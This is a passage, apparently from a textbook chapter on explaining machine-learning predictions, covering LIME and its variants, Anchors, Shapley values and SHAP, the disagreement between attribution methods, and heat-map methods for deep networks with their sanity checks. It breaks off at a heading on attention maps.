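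The linear model also may not reproduce the prediction it explains. In document 2, it gives 0.7 instead of 0.9. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) explained 160 predictions of neural networks on 16 data sets, and LIME's model never matched the network's output exactly. However, half of the data sets were classification tasks in which the network returned only a label, +1 or −1. A linear model fitted to a mixture of these labels will rarely give exactly +1 or −1, so the result is weaker evidence against LIME than it seems.

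Koriche and colleagues propose sparse linear models that must match the original prediction. For example, a predicted interest rate of 8% might consist of −3 points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history. LIME sometimes fits the variants better because it does not have to meet this condition. Its error on one data set of business records was 0.190, compared with 0.224 for the best constrained model. But the constrained models did better on relevance, which measures how close the network's output stays to the original prediction among inputs to which the linear model gives the same value. Increasing the number of variants did not close this gap. The comparison favours their framework, which is designed to optimise relevance.

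A model's owner can also deliberately make such explanations misleading.

### Proposed repairs

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists 48 variants of LIME and related methods. Most change how LIME draws samples or fits the surrogate.

Some variants of LIME aim mainly at stability. S-LIME estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs. BayLIME uses Bayesian regression, which can combine the samples with prior knowledge about the weights. OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fidelity. DLIME replaces random samples with nearby training cases, but *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that this can approximate the model badly where training cases are scarce. Stability alone is also a weak goal, since a method that always drew the same two bars for document 2 would be stable but still hide the interaction.

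Newer methods choose their samples more carefully. Green LIME uses the statistical theory of experimental design to reduce the number of queries. EAGLE, from *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026), looks for the variants that provide the most information about the weights, while accounting for their distance from the original. It also reports how uncertain the weights are.

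Other methods replace the linear model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that a non-linear surrogate had lower errors than LIME on diabetes and wine data, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses trees trained like neural networks. A tree could represent document 2 exactly with two questions. But these surrogates can't be drawn as one bar per feature, so the picture is harder to read. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that keeping the linear model but changing the kernel and dropping the limit on features gives Kernel SHAP, whose weights are Shapley values.

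It is hard to say which repair works best, because Knab and colleagues found no available code for about half of the methods, and many papers compare their version only with the original LIME. An analyst can at least repeat the explanation with several seeds and kernel widths, and report how well the linear model fits the variants.

### Anchors: a rule that is enough for the prediction

In the sentence "This movie is not bad", the word "not" supports a positive prediction. A LIME chart does not show which other sentences its weights apply to, so a reader may wrongly expect "not" to have the same effect in "This movie is not good". *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) therefore replaces the weights with an if-then rule: if "not" and "bad" are both present, the prediction is almost always positive.

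An anchor is a set of conditions that the original input meets and that almost guarantees its prediction. An anchor's precision is the share of variants meeting its conditions that get the same prediction as the original. In the experiments, precision had to be at least 95%. Coverage is the share of all variants that meet the conditions, and the method prefers anchors with high coverage.

The two invented documents show how anchors differ from LIME. Suppose a variant keeps each word with probability one half, and outputs above 0.5 count as positive. In document 1, the rule "A is present" has 100% precision and 50% coverage, so A alone is an anchor. In document 2, the same rule has only 50% precision. The anchor there is "A and B are present", which has 100% precision and 25% coverage, and it shows the interaction between A and B that the two equal bars did not show.

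To find an anchor, the algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each stage. It uses most of its queries on candidates that are hard to tell apart, and it accepts a rule only when there is strong evidence that the rule's precision is high enough. It returns the anchor with the highest coverage among those it finds.

The variants are sometimes more realistic than LIME's. For text, the method replaces words with similar words of the same part of speech instead of deleting them. But for images, it superimposes another photograph on the hidden parts, which Ribeiro and colleagues admit is quite unrealistic. In one example, the anchor for a system that answered questions about a photograph was the single word "What". The system answered "dog" to almost any question beginning with "What", including "What floor is featured in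 this picture?".

### The user study of anchors

The study involved 26 students with some training in machine learning. They saw one or two explanations and then predicted what a model would do with new inputs. The models predicted income and rearrest, and answered questions about two photographs. The students could answer "I don't know" and were supposed to predict only if they were very confident. The table shows the results after one explanation.

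| Task | Correct, no explanation | Correct, LIME | Correct, anchor | Answered, LIME | Answered, anchor | Seconds, LIME | Seconds, anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Rearrest | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Photograph 1 | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Photograph 2 | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

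The percentages of correct predictions leave out "I don't know" answers. With anchors, the students were nearly always right when they made a prediction, and they were faster than with LIME, but they predicted only about half as often. For income, LIME users correctly predicted about 61% of all cases and got 28% wrong, while anchor users correctly predicted 43% and got none wrong. Anchors are therefore better when a wrong belief about the model is harmful, but LIME users made more correct predictions in all four tasks.

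After a second explanation, 95.8% of the students' predictions for rearrest were correct with anchors and 72.9% with LIME. For income, LIME was slightly ahead, with 89.9% against 87.4%. Each percentage comes from only about half of the 26 students, so small differences mean little. In a poll, 21 of the students preferred anchors.

Anchors become long when a prediction is close to the boundary between two classes. In one case, a model gave a 57% probability that a man earned over $50,000 a year, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age group, occupation and country. Such a rule applies to hardly anyone else and shows little except that the prediction was near the boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME chart may be more useful here, although readers may still apply it to the wrong cases.

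## Shapley values: dividing a prediction among its features

Shapley values always add up to the prediction they explain, whereas LIME's bars may not. Lloyd Shapley proposed the values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who had worked together. In machine learning, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff.

### The formula and the smallest case

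Let v(S) be the payoff for a set S of features. When feature i joins the set, the payoff changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This change usually depends on which features joined earlier, so the Shapley value of i is its average over all orders in which the M features could join:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S without i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

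Suppose a model returns 1 only if both of its features are 1, and returns 0 otherwise. The baseline input is (0, 0), and we want to explain the prediction for (1, 1). Changing the first feature from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0, and then changing the other raises it to 1. Each feature is changed second in one of the two possible orders, so its average contribution is 0.5. A model that returns half the sum of the two features has the same Shapley values for this input, so we can't tell from the values alone whether the features interact.

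*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) builds the SHAP method on these values. It considers explanations made of a constant plus one number per feature, and shows that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the constant and the numbers add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets 0, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features.

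Most models cannot run with features missing, so SHAP defines v(S) as the expected output for someone who knows only the features in S. In the patient tree from the section on decision trees, 30% of patients are ill, so the expected output is 0.30 when no features are known. For an older smoker, it is 0.60 given only age, 0.38 given only smoking and 0.80 given both. Age raises the expected output by 0.30 if it is added first and by 0.42 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.36. Smoking raises it by 0.08 or 0.20, so its Shapley value is 0.14. The two values add up to 0.50, the difference between 0.30 and 0.80.

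For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is the weight times the feature's distance from its average. The 200 for floor area and 30 for the balcony in the rent model are therefore Shapley values.

### Kernel SHAP: a regression with different weights

Twenty features have about a million subsets and thirty have over a billion, so the formula soon becomes impractical. Kernel SHAP instead fits a weighted linear model to variants of the input, as LIME does. A variant with s of the M features present gets the weight

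(M − 1) / (C(M, s) × s × (M − s)),

where C(M, s) is the number of variants of that size. With four features, the weight is 0.25 for variants with one or three features present and 0.125 for those with two. LIME gives the most weight to variants close to the original, but here a variant with only one feature left counts as much as one with only one feature removed.

The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and the complete variant, so the linear model must match the output exactly for both. For document 2 in the section on LIME, the resulting model is 0.1 + 0.4 × A + 0.4 × B, which correctly gives 0.9 when both words are present. LIME's linear model had the same two weights but gave only 0.7.

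The regression returns exact Shapley values only if it uses all subsets, as *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) points out. If it uses a sample of subsets, the values are estimates and can vary between runs.

### TreeSHAP: exact values for tree ensembles

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents TreeSHAP, which avoids the sampling for trees. To find the expected output for a set S of features, TreeSHAP walks down the tree as in the shortcut for partial dependence, with the features in S in place of the plotted feature.

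Repeating this for every set would take time proportional to T × L × 2ᴹ, for T trees with at most L leaves and M features. TreeSHAP instead sends all sets down the tree at once and records the proportion that reaches each leaf. It tracks each set size separately, because the Shapley formula weights sets by size. The time is then proportional to T × L × D², where D is the maximum depth. With 100 features and trees of depth 10, 2ᴹ is about 10³⁰, while D² is 100. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining one prediction from an ensemble of 1,000 such trees took 0.08 seconds. The values for an ensemble are the sums of the values for its trees.

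An earlier method by Saabas followed only the input's own path through the tree and credited each change in the average output to the feature at that split. Because it considers the features in only one order, it can give absurd results. Suppose model A returns a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, and its tree splits on fever first. Model B adds 10 for anyone with a cough, and its tree splits on cough first. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, then for a patient with both, Saabas's method gives cough 40 points in model A but only 25 in model B, where cough matters more. The Shapley value of cough rises from 30 in model A to 35 in model B.

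Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 online workers to divide the 60-point rise in model A between the two symptoms, and the most common answer was an equal split. Because model A treats both symptoms alike, this result provides little evidence about how people would divide the change in less symmetrical models.

### Reading the plots

A waterfall plot starts at the average output and adds one bar per feature until it reaches the prediction. For the older smoker, it starts at 0.30, rises by 0.14 for smoking and 0.36 for age, and ends at 0.80. Each bar begins where the previous one ended, and their order normally depends only on their size. Subtracting the smoking bar doesn't give the prediction for an older non-smoker. The tree predicts 0.40 for that patient, not 0.66, because the bar's length is an average over the orders in which features can be added, measured against the average patient.

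A force plot puts the same numbers in a single row. Red segments show features that raise the output, blue segments show features that lower it, and the two colors meet at the prediction. The row saves space but leaves no room to label small segments, and it hides interactions, as the waterfall does. Lundberg and colleagues rotated 2,000 of these rows to vertical and placed people with similar attributions next to each other. The resulting plot showed groups of people whose predicted incomes were high or low for similar reasons.

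The beeswarm plot, or summary plot, covers a whole data set. Each feature has a row, and each person has one dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position is the Shapley value, its colour shows whether the feature's value is low or high, and dots pile up where many people have similar Shapley values. Lundberg and colleagues drew one for a boosted model of deaths over 20 years among 9,932 people. Age was in the top row, and its dots changed colour smoothly from low to high risk. Systolic blood pressure had a large effect for only a minority, whose dots formed a long tail to the right.

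The rows are sorted by the sum of the absolute Shapley values, so a feature with large effects on a few people can rank low. A feature with a value of 0.02 for each of 1,000 people, a sum of 20, would rank above one with a value of 1.5 for ten people and zero for the rest, a sum of 15. The reader also cannot tell which dots in different rows belong to the same person, so the plot does not show which features act together.

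A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its Shapley value on the vertical axis. If people with the same blood pressure have dots at different heights, the model contains an interaction. Colouring the dots by age showed that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people. But one colour scale can show only one interaction, and part of the joint effect appears in the plot for age instead.

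SHAP interaction values separate this joint effect from the effect of each feature alone. In the patient tree, age and smoking together add 0.12 more than the sum of what each adds alone. This 0.12 is the interaction, and the main effects are 0.30 for age and 0.08 for smoking. The ordinary Shapley values split the interaction equally between the two features. Computing the interaction values for all pairs takes about M times as long as computing the ordinary values.

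### Interventional and conditional values

The expected output given some of the features can mean two things. For example, suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, although x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the input is (1, 1).

| Features in S | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only x₁ | 1 | 1 |
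| Only x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional version keeps x₂ at 1 and draws x₁ from the data as if the two were unrelated, so the average output stays at 0.5. The conditional version uses only cases with x₂ = 1, where x₁ is also 1, so the average output rises to 1. The Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ are 0.5 and 0 in the interventional version, and 0.25 and 0.25 in the conditional one.

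Interventional values describe the model and never credit a feature that cannot change its output, so they are the natural choice for a developer looking for a bug. An auditor may want conditional values, which describe the information in the data, if a lender's model ignores ethnicity but uses a postcode that reveals it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that both choices have serious drawbacks.

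Like partial dependence, the interventional version uses unrealistic inputs, here x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1. The conditional version requires an estimate of how every subset of features relates to the rest. Its values also depend on which features the analyst includes, so two fairness audits could report different numbers for the same model. Suppose a model returns 1 only if A and B are both 1, where A and B are independent and each is 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), each feature gets 0.375. If the analyst adds C, a copy of B that the model does not use, A rises to 0.417, while B falls to 0.167 and C also gets 0.167.

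Frye and co-authors proposed counting only orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₁ is known to cause x₂, their method gives x₁ the full 0.5 even in the conditional version. Kumar and colleagues object that the results depend heavily on what the analyst already knows about the causes.

A chart labeled SHAP may show either conditional or interventional values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations, but Kernel SHAP treats the features as independent and so computes interventional values. The original TreeSHAP estimates conditional values from the training cases in each leaf, but it gives zero to any feature that no tree splits on. For a tree that uses only x₁, it would therefore give 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to the other feature. A later version of TreeSHAP computes interventional values.

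### Do the values answer a definite question?

Kumar and colleagues doubt that either version usefully measures importance. If a model multiplies independent features that each average 0, every feature gets an equal share of the output. For example, if two features have the values 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, even though one value is a hundred times larger.

A positive Shapley value also doesn't show whether increasing a feature would increase the output. Their example is the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and a Shapley value of +2. Raising x further would lower that person's output, because 2 is the maximum.

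One possible reply is that Shapley values explain why the output differs from the average output, but that average may not correspond to any real case. In the copy example it is 0.5, which the model never returns. Using a specific reference person makes the comparison clearer, though each value still averages the effects of many partial changes and does not show the effect of any one of them.

Marques-Silva and co-authors object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant one has a non-zero value.

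Shapley values can give zero to the feature that determines an output and a nonzero value to an irrelevant one. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no features and returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns 0 if x₂ = 1 and 4 if x₂ = 0. All four inputs are equally common, so the average output is 1.5. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output of 1, and x₂ is irrelevant. But adding x₁ first lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, and adding it second raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. These changes average to 0, so x₁ gets a Shapley value of 0 and x₂ gets −0.5.

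Critics have replied that relevance and attribution measure different things. In the example, x₂ = 1 does rule out the output of 4. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues in response that people commonly take a value of 0 to mean no importance, and that this reading is wrong for a feature that decides the prediction. Both points are correct, so a missing bar does not prove that a feature is unimportant.

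It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones even for functions whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, but leaves open how common this is among such functions. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the examples to models with continuous inputs and outputs.

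The group's more recent work keeps the Shapley formula and changes the payoff. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problems to the usual choice of v, not to Shapley values themselves. One alternative is a payoff of 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example above, x₁ would then get 1 and x₂ would get 0. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, report changes to existing SHAP software that remove some of the known problems with almost no loss of speed. However, according to *Shapley Revisited* (2025), deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no efficient method can always give every irrelevant feature a zero.

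### When explanation methods disagree

Different attribution methods often produce different charts for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The interviews led to six measures. Four compare the k most important features in two explanations. The first is the share of these features that appear in both explanations, and the other three count only the shared features that also have the same rank, the same sign, or the same rank and sign. Suppose one explanation lists age (+), prior crimes (+) and sex (−), and another lists age (−), race (+) and prior crimes (+). They share two of three features, but only age has the same rank, only prior crimes has the same sign, and no feature has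 the same rank and sign. The remaining two measures compare the order of all features, or of a selection that interests the user.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how a network's output responds to tiny changes in its input. They used data on 4,937 defendants with COMPAS scores and 1,000 German loan applicants, as well as news texts and photographs.

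| Data and model | Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | All 15 pairs | 14 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite order for several defendants |
| News texts, neural network | Most pairs | Under 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank |
| Photographs, superpixels | LIME and Kernel SHAP | Rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, single pixels | Two gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation of 0.001 |

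Agreement on the top features looked better for COMPAS, but this comparison used the top five of only seven features, and two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average. Kernel SHAP used all 128 subsets for COMPAS, so its values were exact and sampling noise does not explain the disagreement with it. The methods measure different things, as the two versions of SHAP do, so their charts can differ and both be correct.

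In a second study, 25 people, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews, saw five pairs of COMPAS explanations chosen because they disagreed strongly. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient times Input in 7.0% of those that involved it. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third said that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky because analysts would favour charts that confirm what they already believe and reject a correct warning like the asthma term.

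Fourteen participants reported such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them followed personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity. Krishna and colleagues' headline figure of 86% combines the first two groups, which make up 12 of the 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree more, with an adjustable target for how much they agree. This would make charts more consistent, but two methods can agree on a misleading answer. Choosing between methods by measuring their faithfulness is also hard because the proposed measures conflict, as *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* discusses.

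*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) recommends defining the task first. It proves that for moderately rich classes of models, such as neural networks, some widely used methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The result covers every method whose attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, and whose attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of the attributions for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet these conditions. When the question is specific, running the model many times can work better. A loan applicant who wants to know whether paying off a debt would change the decision needs the model's output with the debt removed, which a Shapley value does not provide.

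## Deep networks: heat maps over the input

A heat map colours each pixel of an image, or each word of a text, by its attribution. LIME and Kernel SHAP can map an image patch by patch, but they have to run the model on many variants of the image. Deep networks allow a faster method, because software can calculate how the output depends on every pixel in one backward pass through the layers.

### Gradient maps

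The gradient of a class score gives, for each input value, the rate at which the score changes when that value rises slightly and the others stay fixed. The rent model's gradient consists of its weights, 10 and 60, for every flat, whereas a deep network's gradient differs from image to image.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used this gradient to rank the pixels of a photograph. A colour image has three values per pixel, so they used the largest of the three absolute gradients. They also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph. A pixel is bright if a small change to it would strongly raise or lower the score.

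These maps contain information about where objects are, even though the network learned only from class labels. When Simonyan and colleagues turned them into boxes around objects for a 2013 competition, their error rate was 46.4% with five guesses per image. The winning system, which was trained on object locations, had an error rate of 29.9%.

However, the gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

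f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and the map would leave x blank, even though the output would fall to 0 if x did.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve this by collecting gradients along the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. The attribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for feature i on the straight line from x′ to x.

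In the example, the baseline is 0 and the gradient is computed at four evenly spaced points between 0 and 2. It is 1 at 0.25 and 0.75, and 0 at 1.25 and 1.75. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. For a real network, 20 to 300 gradient computations are usually enough.

The result equals the change in output, f(2) − f(0) = 1. In general, the attributions of all features add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Shapley values have the same property but can divide the total differently. For a model that returns the smaller of two features, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients give the first feature 1 and the second 0, because the first is smaller all along the line. Shapley values give each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer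 over the other is somewhat subjective.

They also prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal attributions to interchangeable features with equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that such proofs only compare methods within a class chosen in advance, so they do not show that integrated gradients are the best possible attributions.

The baseline for images is usually black. With this baseline, a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets no attribution, however much the network relies on it. In a photograph of a black cat, the darkest fur would be blank in the heat map. A white baseline would leave white pixels blank instead.

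### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works with larger regions. It is designed for convolutional networks, whose layers consist of channels. A channel is a grid of activations that shows how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each position in the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine the channels of the last convolutional layer, which they expect to offer the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail:

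1. Run the network on the image and store the grid Aᵏ of each channel k.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score, before its conversion into a probability, with respect to every value in these grids.
3. Average the gradients over each grid. The result αₖ is the weight of channel k for this class.
4. Add up the grids multiplied by their weights, and set negative values to zero: map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
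5. Enlarge the map to the size of the image.

Take an invented network with two channels and a grid of four positions:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, weight 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Channel 2, weight −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 2 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Map | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Setting negative values to zero removes regions that probably belong to other classes. Without this step, maps sometimes covered more than the target object. However, the step also hides evidence against the class, such as the strong negative value at the top right.

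The map is coarse because the last convolutional layer of the VGG network has a grid of only 14 × 14, so each value covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels in a photograph of 224 × 224. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph gives the red and blue blobs their smooth outlines. Averaging the gradients also loses information, since a channel that supports the class on the left of the image and counts against it on the right can end up with a weight of zero.

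On VGG, bounding boxes based on Grad-CAM had a localization error of 56.5% for the network's first guess, compared with 61.1% for gradient maps. These rates measure how well a map locates objects, but a faithful map does not always highlight the object. For the husky and wolf classifier in the LIME study, a faithful map should highlight the snow, because the classifier relied on it.

To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged map by a map from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. The result, called Guided Grad-CAM, shows fine structures such as a cat's stripes.

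### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the class score backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each unit passes all the relevance it receives to the units below, a rule that *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) compares to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits. In the basic version, each lower unit gets a share proportional to its contribution, which is its activation times the connecting weight.

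Suppose a small network has the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 and computes

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) = 4
h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂) = 1
output = h₁ + 2h₂ = 6.

The output is the sum of 4 from h₁ and 2 from h₂, so these are their relevances. Each input contributed 2 to h₁, so h₁'s relevance of 4 splits into 2 and 2. For h₂, x₁ contributed −1 and x₂ contributed 2, which add up to 1, so h₂'s relevance of 2 splits into −2 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. In total, x₁ receives 0 and x₂ receives 6.

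In networks of this type without added constants, the basic rule gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient. Near this input the output is 3x₂, which again gives 0 and 6. The rule divides by the sum of contributions, so when that sum is close to zero, a small relevance can split into huge positive and negative parts. Most users therefore modify the rule. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator, which absorbs part of the relevance. The γ-rule favours positive contributions by increasing the positive weights.

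| Rule for the lower layer | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| ε = 1 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| γ = 1 | 1.33 | 4.67 | 6 |

The network is the same in all three rows, but x₁ is irrelevant in one and clearly relevant in the others. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes the main issue with the modified rules as the need to tune these settings, or mix rules, for each data set. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that LRP can give different attributions for two networks that give identical outputs for every input. Gradients and integrated gradients avoid this because they depend only on the function the network computes.

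### SmoothGrad and occlusion

Gradient maps of deep networks often look like noise. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes a map for each of N noisy copies and averages the maps:

(1/N) × [E(x + g₁) + … + E(x + g_N)],

where E is the original method and each g is a random disturbance. For a linear model this changes nothing, because the gradient is the same everywhere. For a deep network, the map now describes the neighbourhood of the image, and the analyst has to choose how large that neighbourhood is.

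In occlusion, the analyst covers one patch of the image at a time, runs the network again and records how much the class score falls, which requires no gradients. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used this to find the parts of a scene that matter for classification. The numbers are easy to interpret, but moving a patch of 16 pixels in steps of 8 across a photograph of 224 × 224 takes 729 runs. Images with a covered patch are also unrealistic inputs. And if the network can recognise a face from either eye, covering one eye at a time changes the score little, so both look unimportant.

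### One set of attributions, several pictures

Even after choosing a method, the analyst has to turn numbers into colours. Take four patches with attributions of 40, −4, 2 and 0, and three common ways of drawing them:

| Attribution | Absolute value, scaled to the maximum | Absolute value, clipped at 4 | Signed colours, clipped at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 100% | Red, 100% |
| −4 | 10% | 100% | Blue, 100% |
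| 2 | 5% | 50% | Red, 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | White |

The first picture appears to show one important patch, and the second appears to show two equally important ones. Only the third shows that one of the two counts against the class. Clipping is useful because a few extreme pixels can otherwise make all the others invisible, but the reader needs to know the clipping limit.

Scaling each map to its own maximum also makes maps hard to compare, because an image with attributions of at most 0.001 can look as vivid as one with attributions of up to 10. Blurring a map makes it easier to read, but neighbouring pixels with attributions of 5 and −5 average to 0 and disappear. A caption should therefore give the method, baseline, colour scale, clipping limit and any smoothing.

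### Sanity checks with random weights and labels

A map can look convincing and have little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. The weight test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the new maps with the originals. The label test trains one network on the correct labels and another on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares their maps. Random weights erase what the network learned about the classes, and shuffled labels prevent it from learning this, so in both tests a map that explains the network's predictions should change.

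They ran the weight test on the Inception network for photographs, and both tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the digit is still mostly positive |
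| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Outline of the object remains, signs change | Outline remains, signs change |

A viewer could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients map after several blocks of Inception had been randomised. But the map's rank correlation with the original, taking signs into account, dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because the method multiplies by the input, and multiplying a picture of a white digit on black by random numbers still gives a picture of the digit.

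Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. They explain this using a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is constant in uniform areas and changes at edges, so edges appear in the map even if the weights are random. A viewer who recognizes the object can easily mistake its outline for an explanation of the network's output.

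### Objections and current use

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the randomization test ranked methods differently from another measure of quality. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which do badly on the randomization test, identified the influential regions better than gradients and integrated gradients did. Binder and colleagues do not treat this measure as perfect, since blurring creates unusual images too, but it at least tests explanations of the trained network rather than a randomized one.

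They give two reasons for the disagreement. One is that the weight test favors noisy maps. Its similarity measures give nearly the best possible score when two maps are unrelated, so a method that drew random dots would pass easily. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble such noise.

The other reason is that randomising the top layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the grass in a photograph, the grass cannot affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one activation is ten times as large as another and both receive random, normally distributed weights, the larger one still makes the larger contribution in absolute value about 94% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past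 a layer unchanged, randomising that layer may hardly affect the predictions.

The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) combined two objects in one image and trained networks to classify only one of them. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object and passed the modified test. This weakens the original finding against Guided Backpropagation, though the artificial task made the correct answer unusually clear.

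Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model should change its explanations. They recommend using the test only to check whether there is an effect, not to rank methods that pass. Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, propose two fixes. The first averages over noisy inputs to reduce the influence of noise. The second checks whether maps become more complex when all weights are random, which avoids comparing pairs of maps.

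Researchers still use the original test widely, often with these reservations. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic and reports that maps from one variant of LRP were almost identical after the last three layers were randomised. In *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather models, integrated gradients did fairly well on the test, contrary to their earlier reputation. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tested a method whose maps resemble edge drawings. With random weights, the selected regions overlapped the originals by only 4%, so edge-like maps do not prove that a method ignores the model.

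Whether two heat maps count as similar can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared maps from a trained and a randomised image transformer. The maps were almost the same by cosine similarity (0.963), but their top tenths of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. Smooth maps with only positive values have a high cosine similarity even when their peaks are in different places.

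### Attention maps

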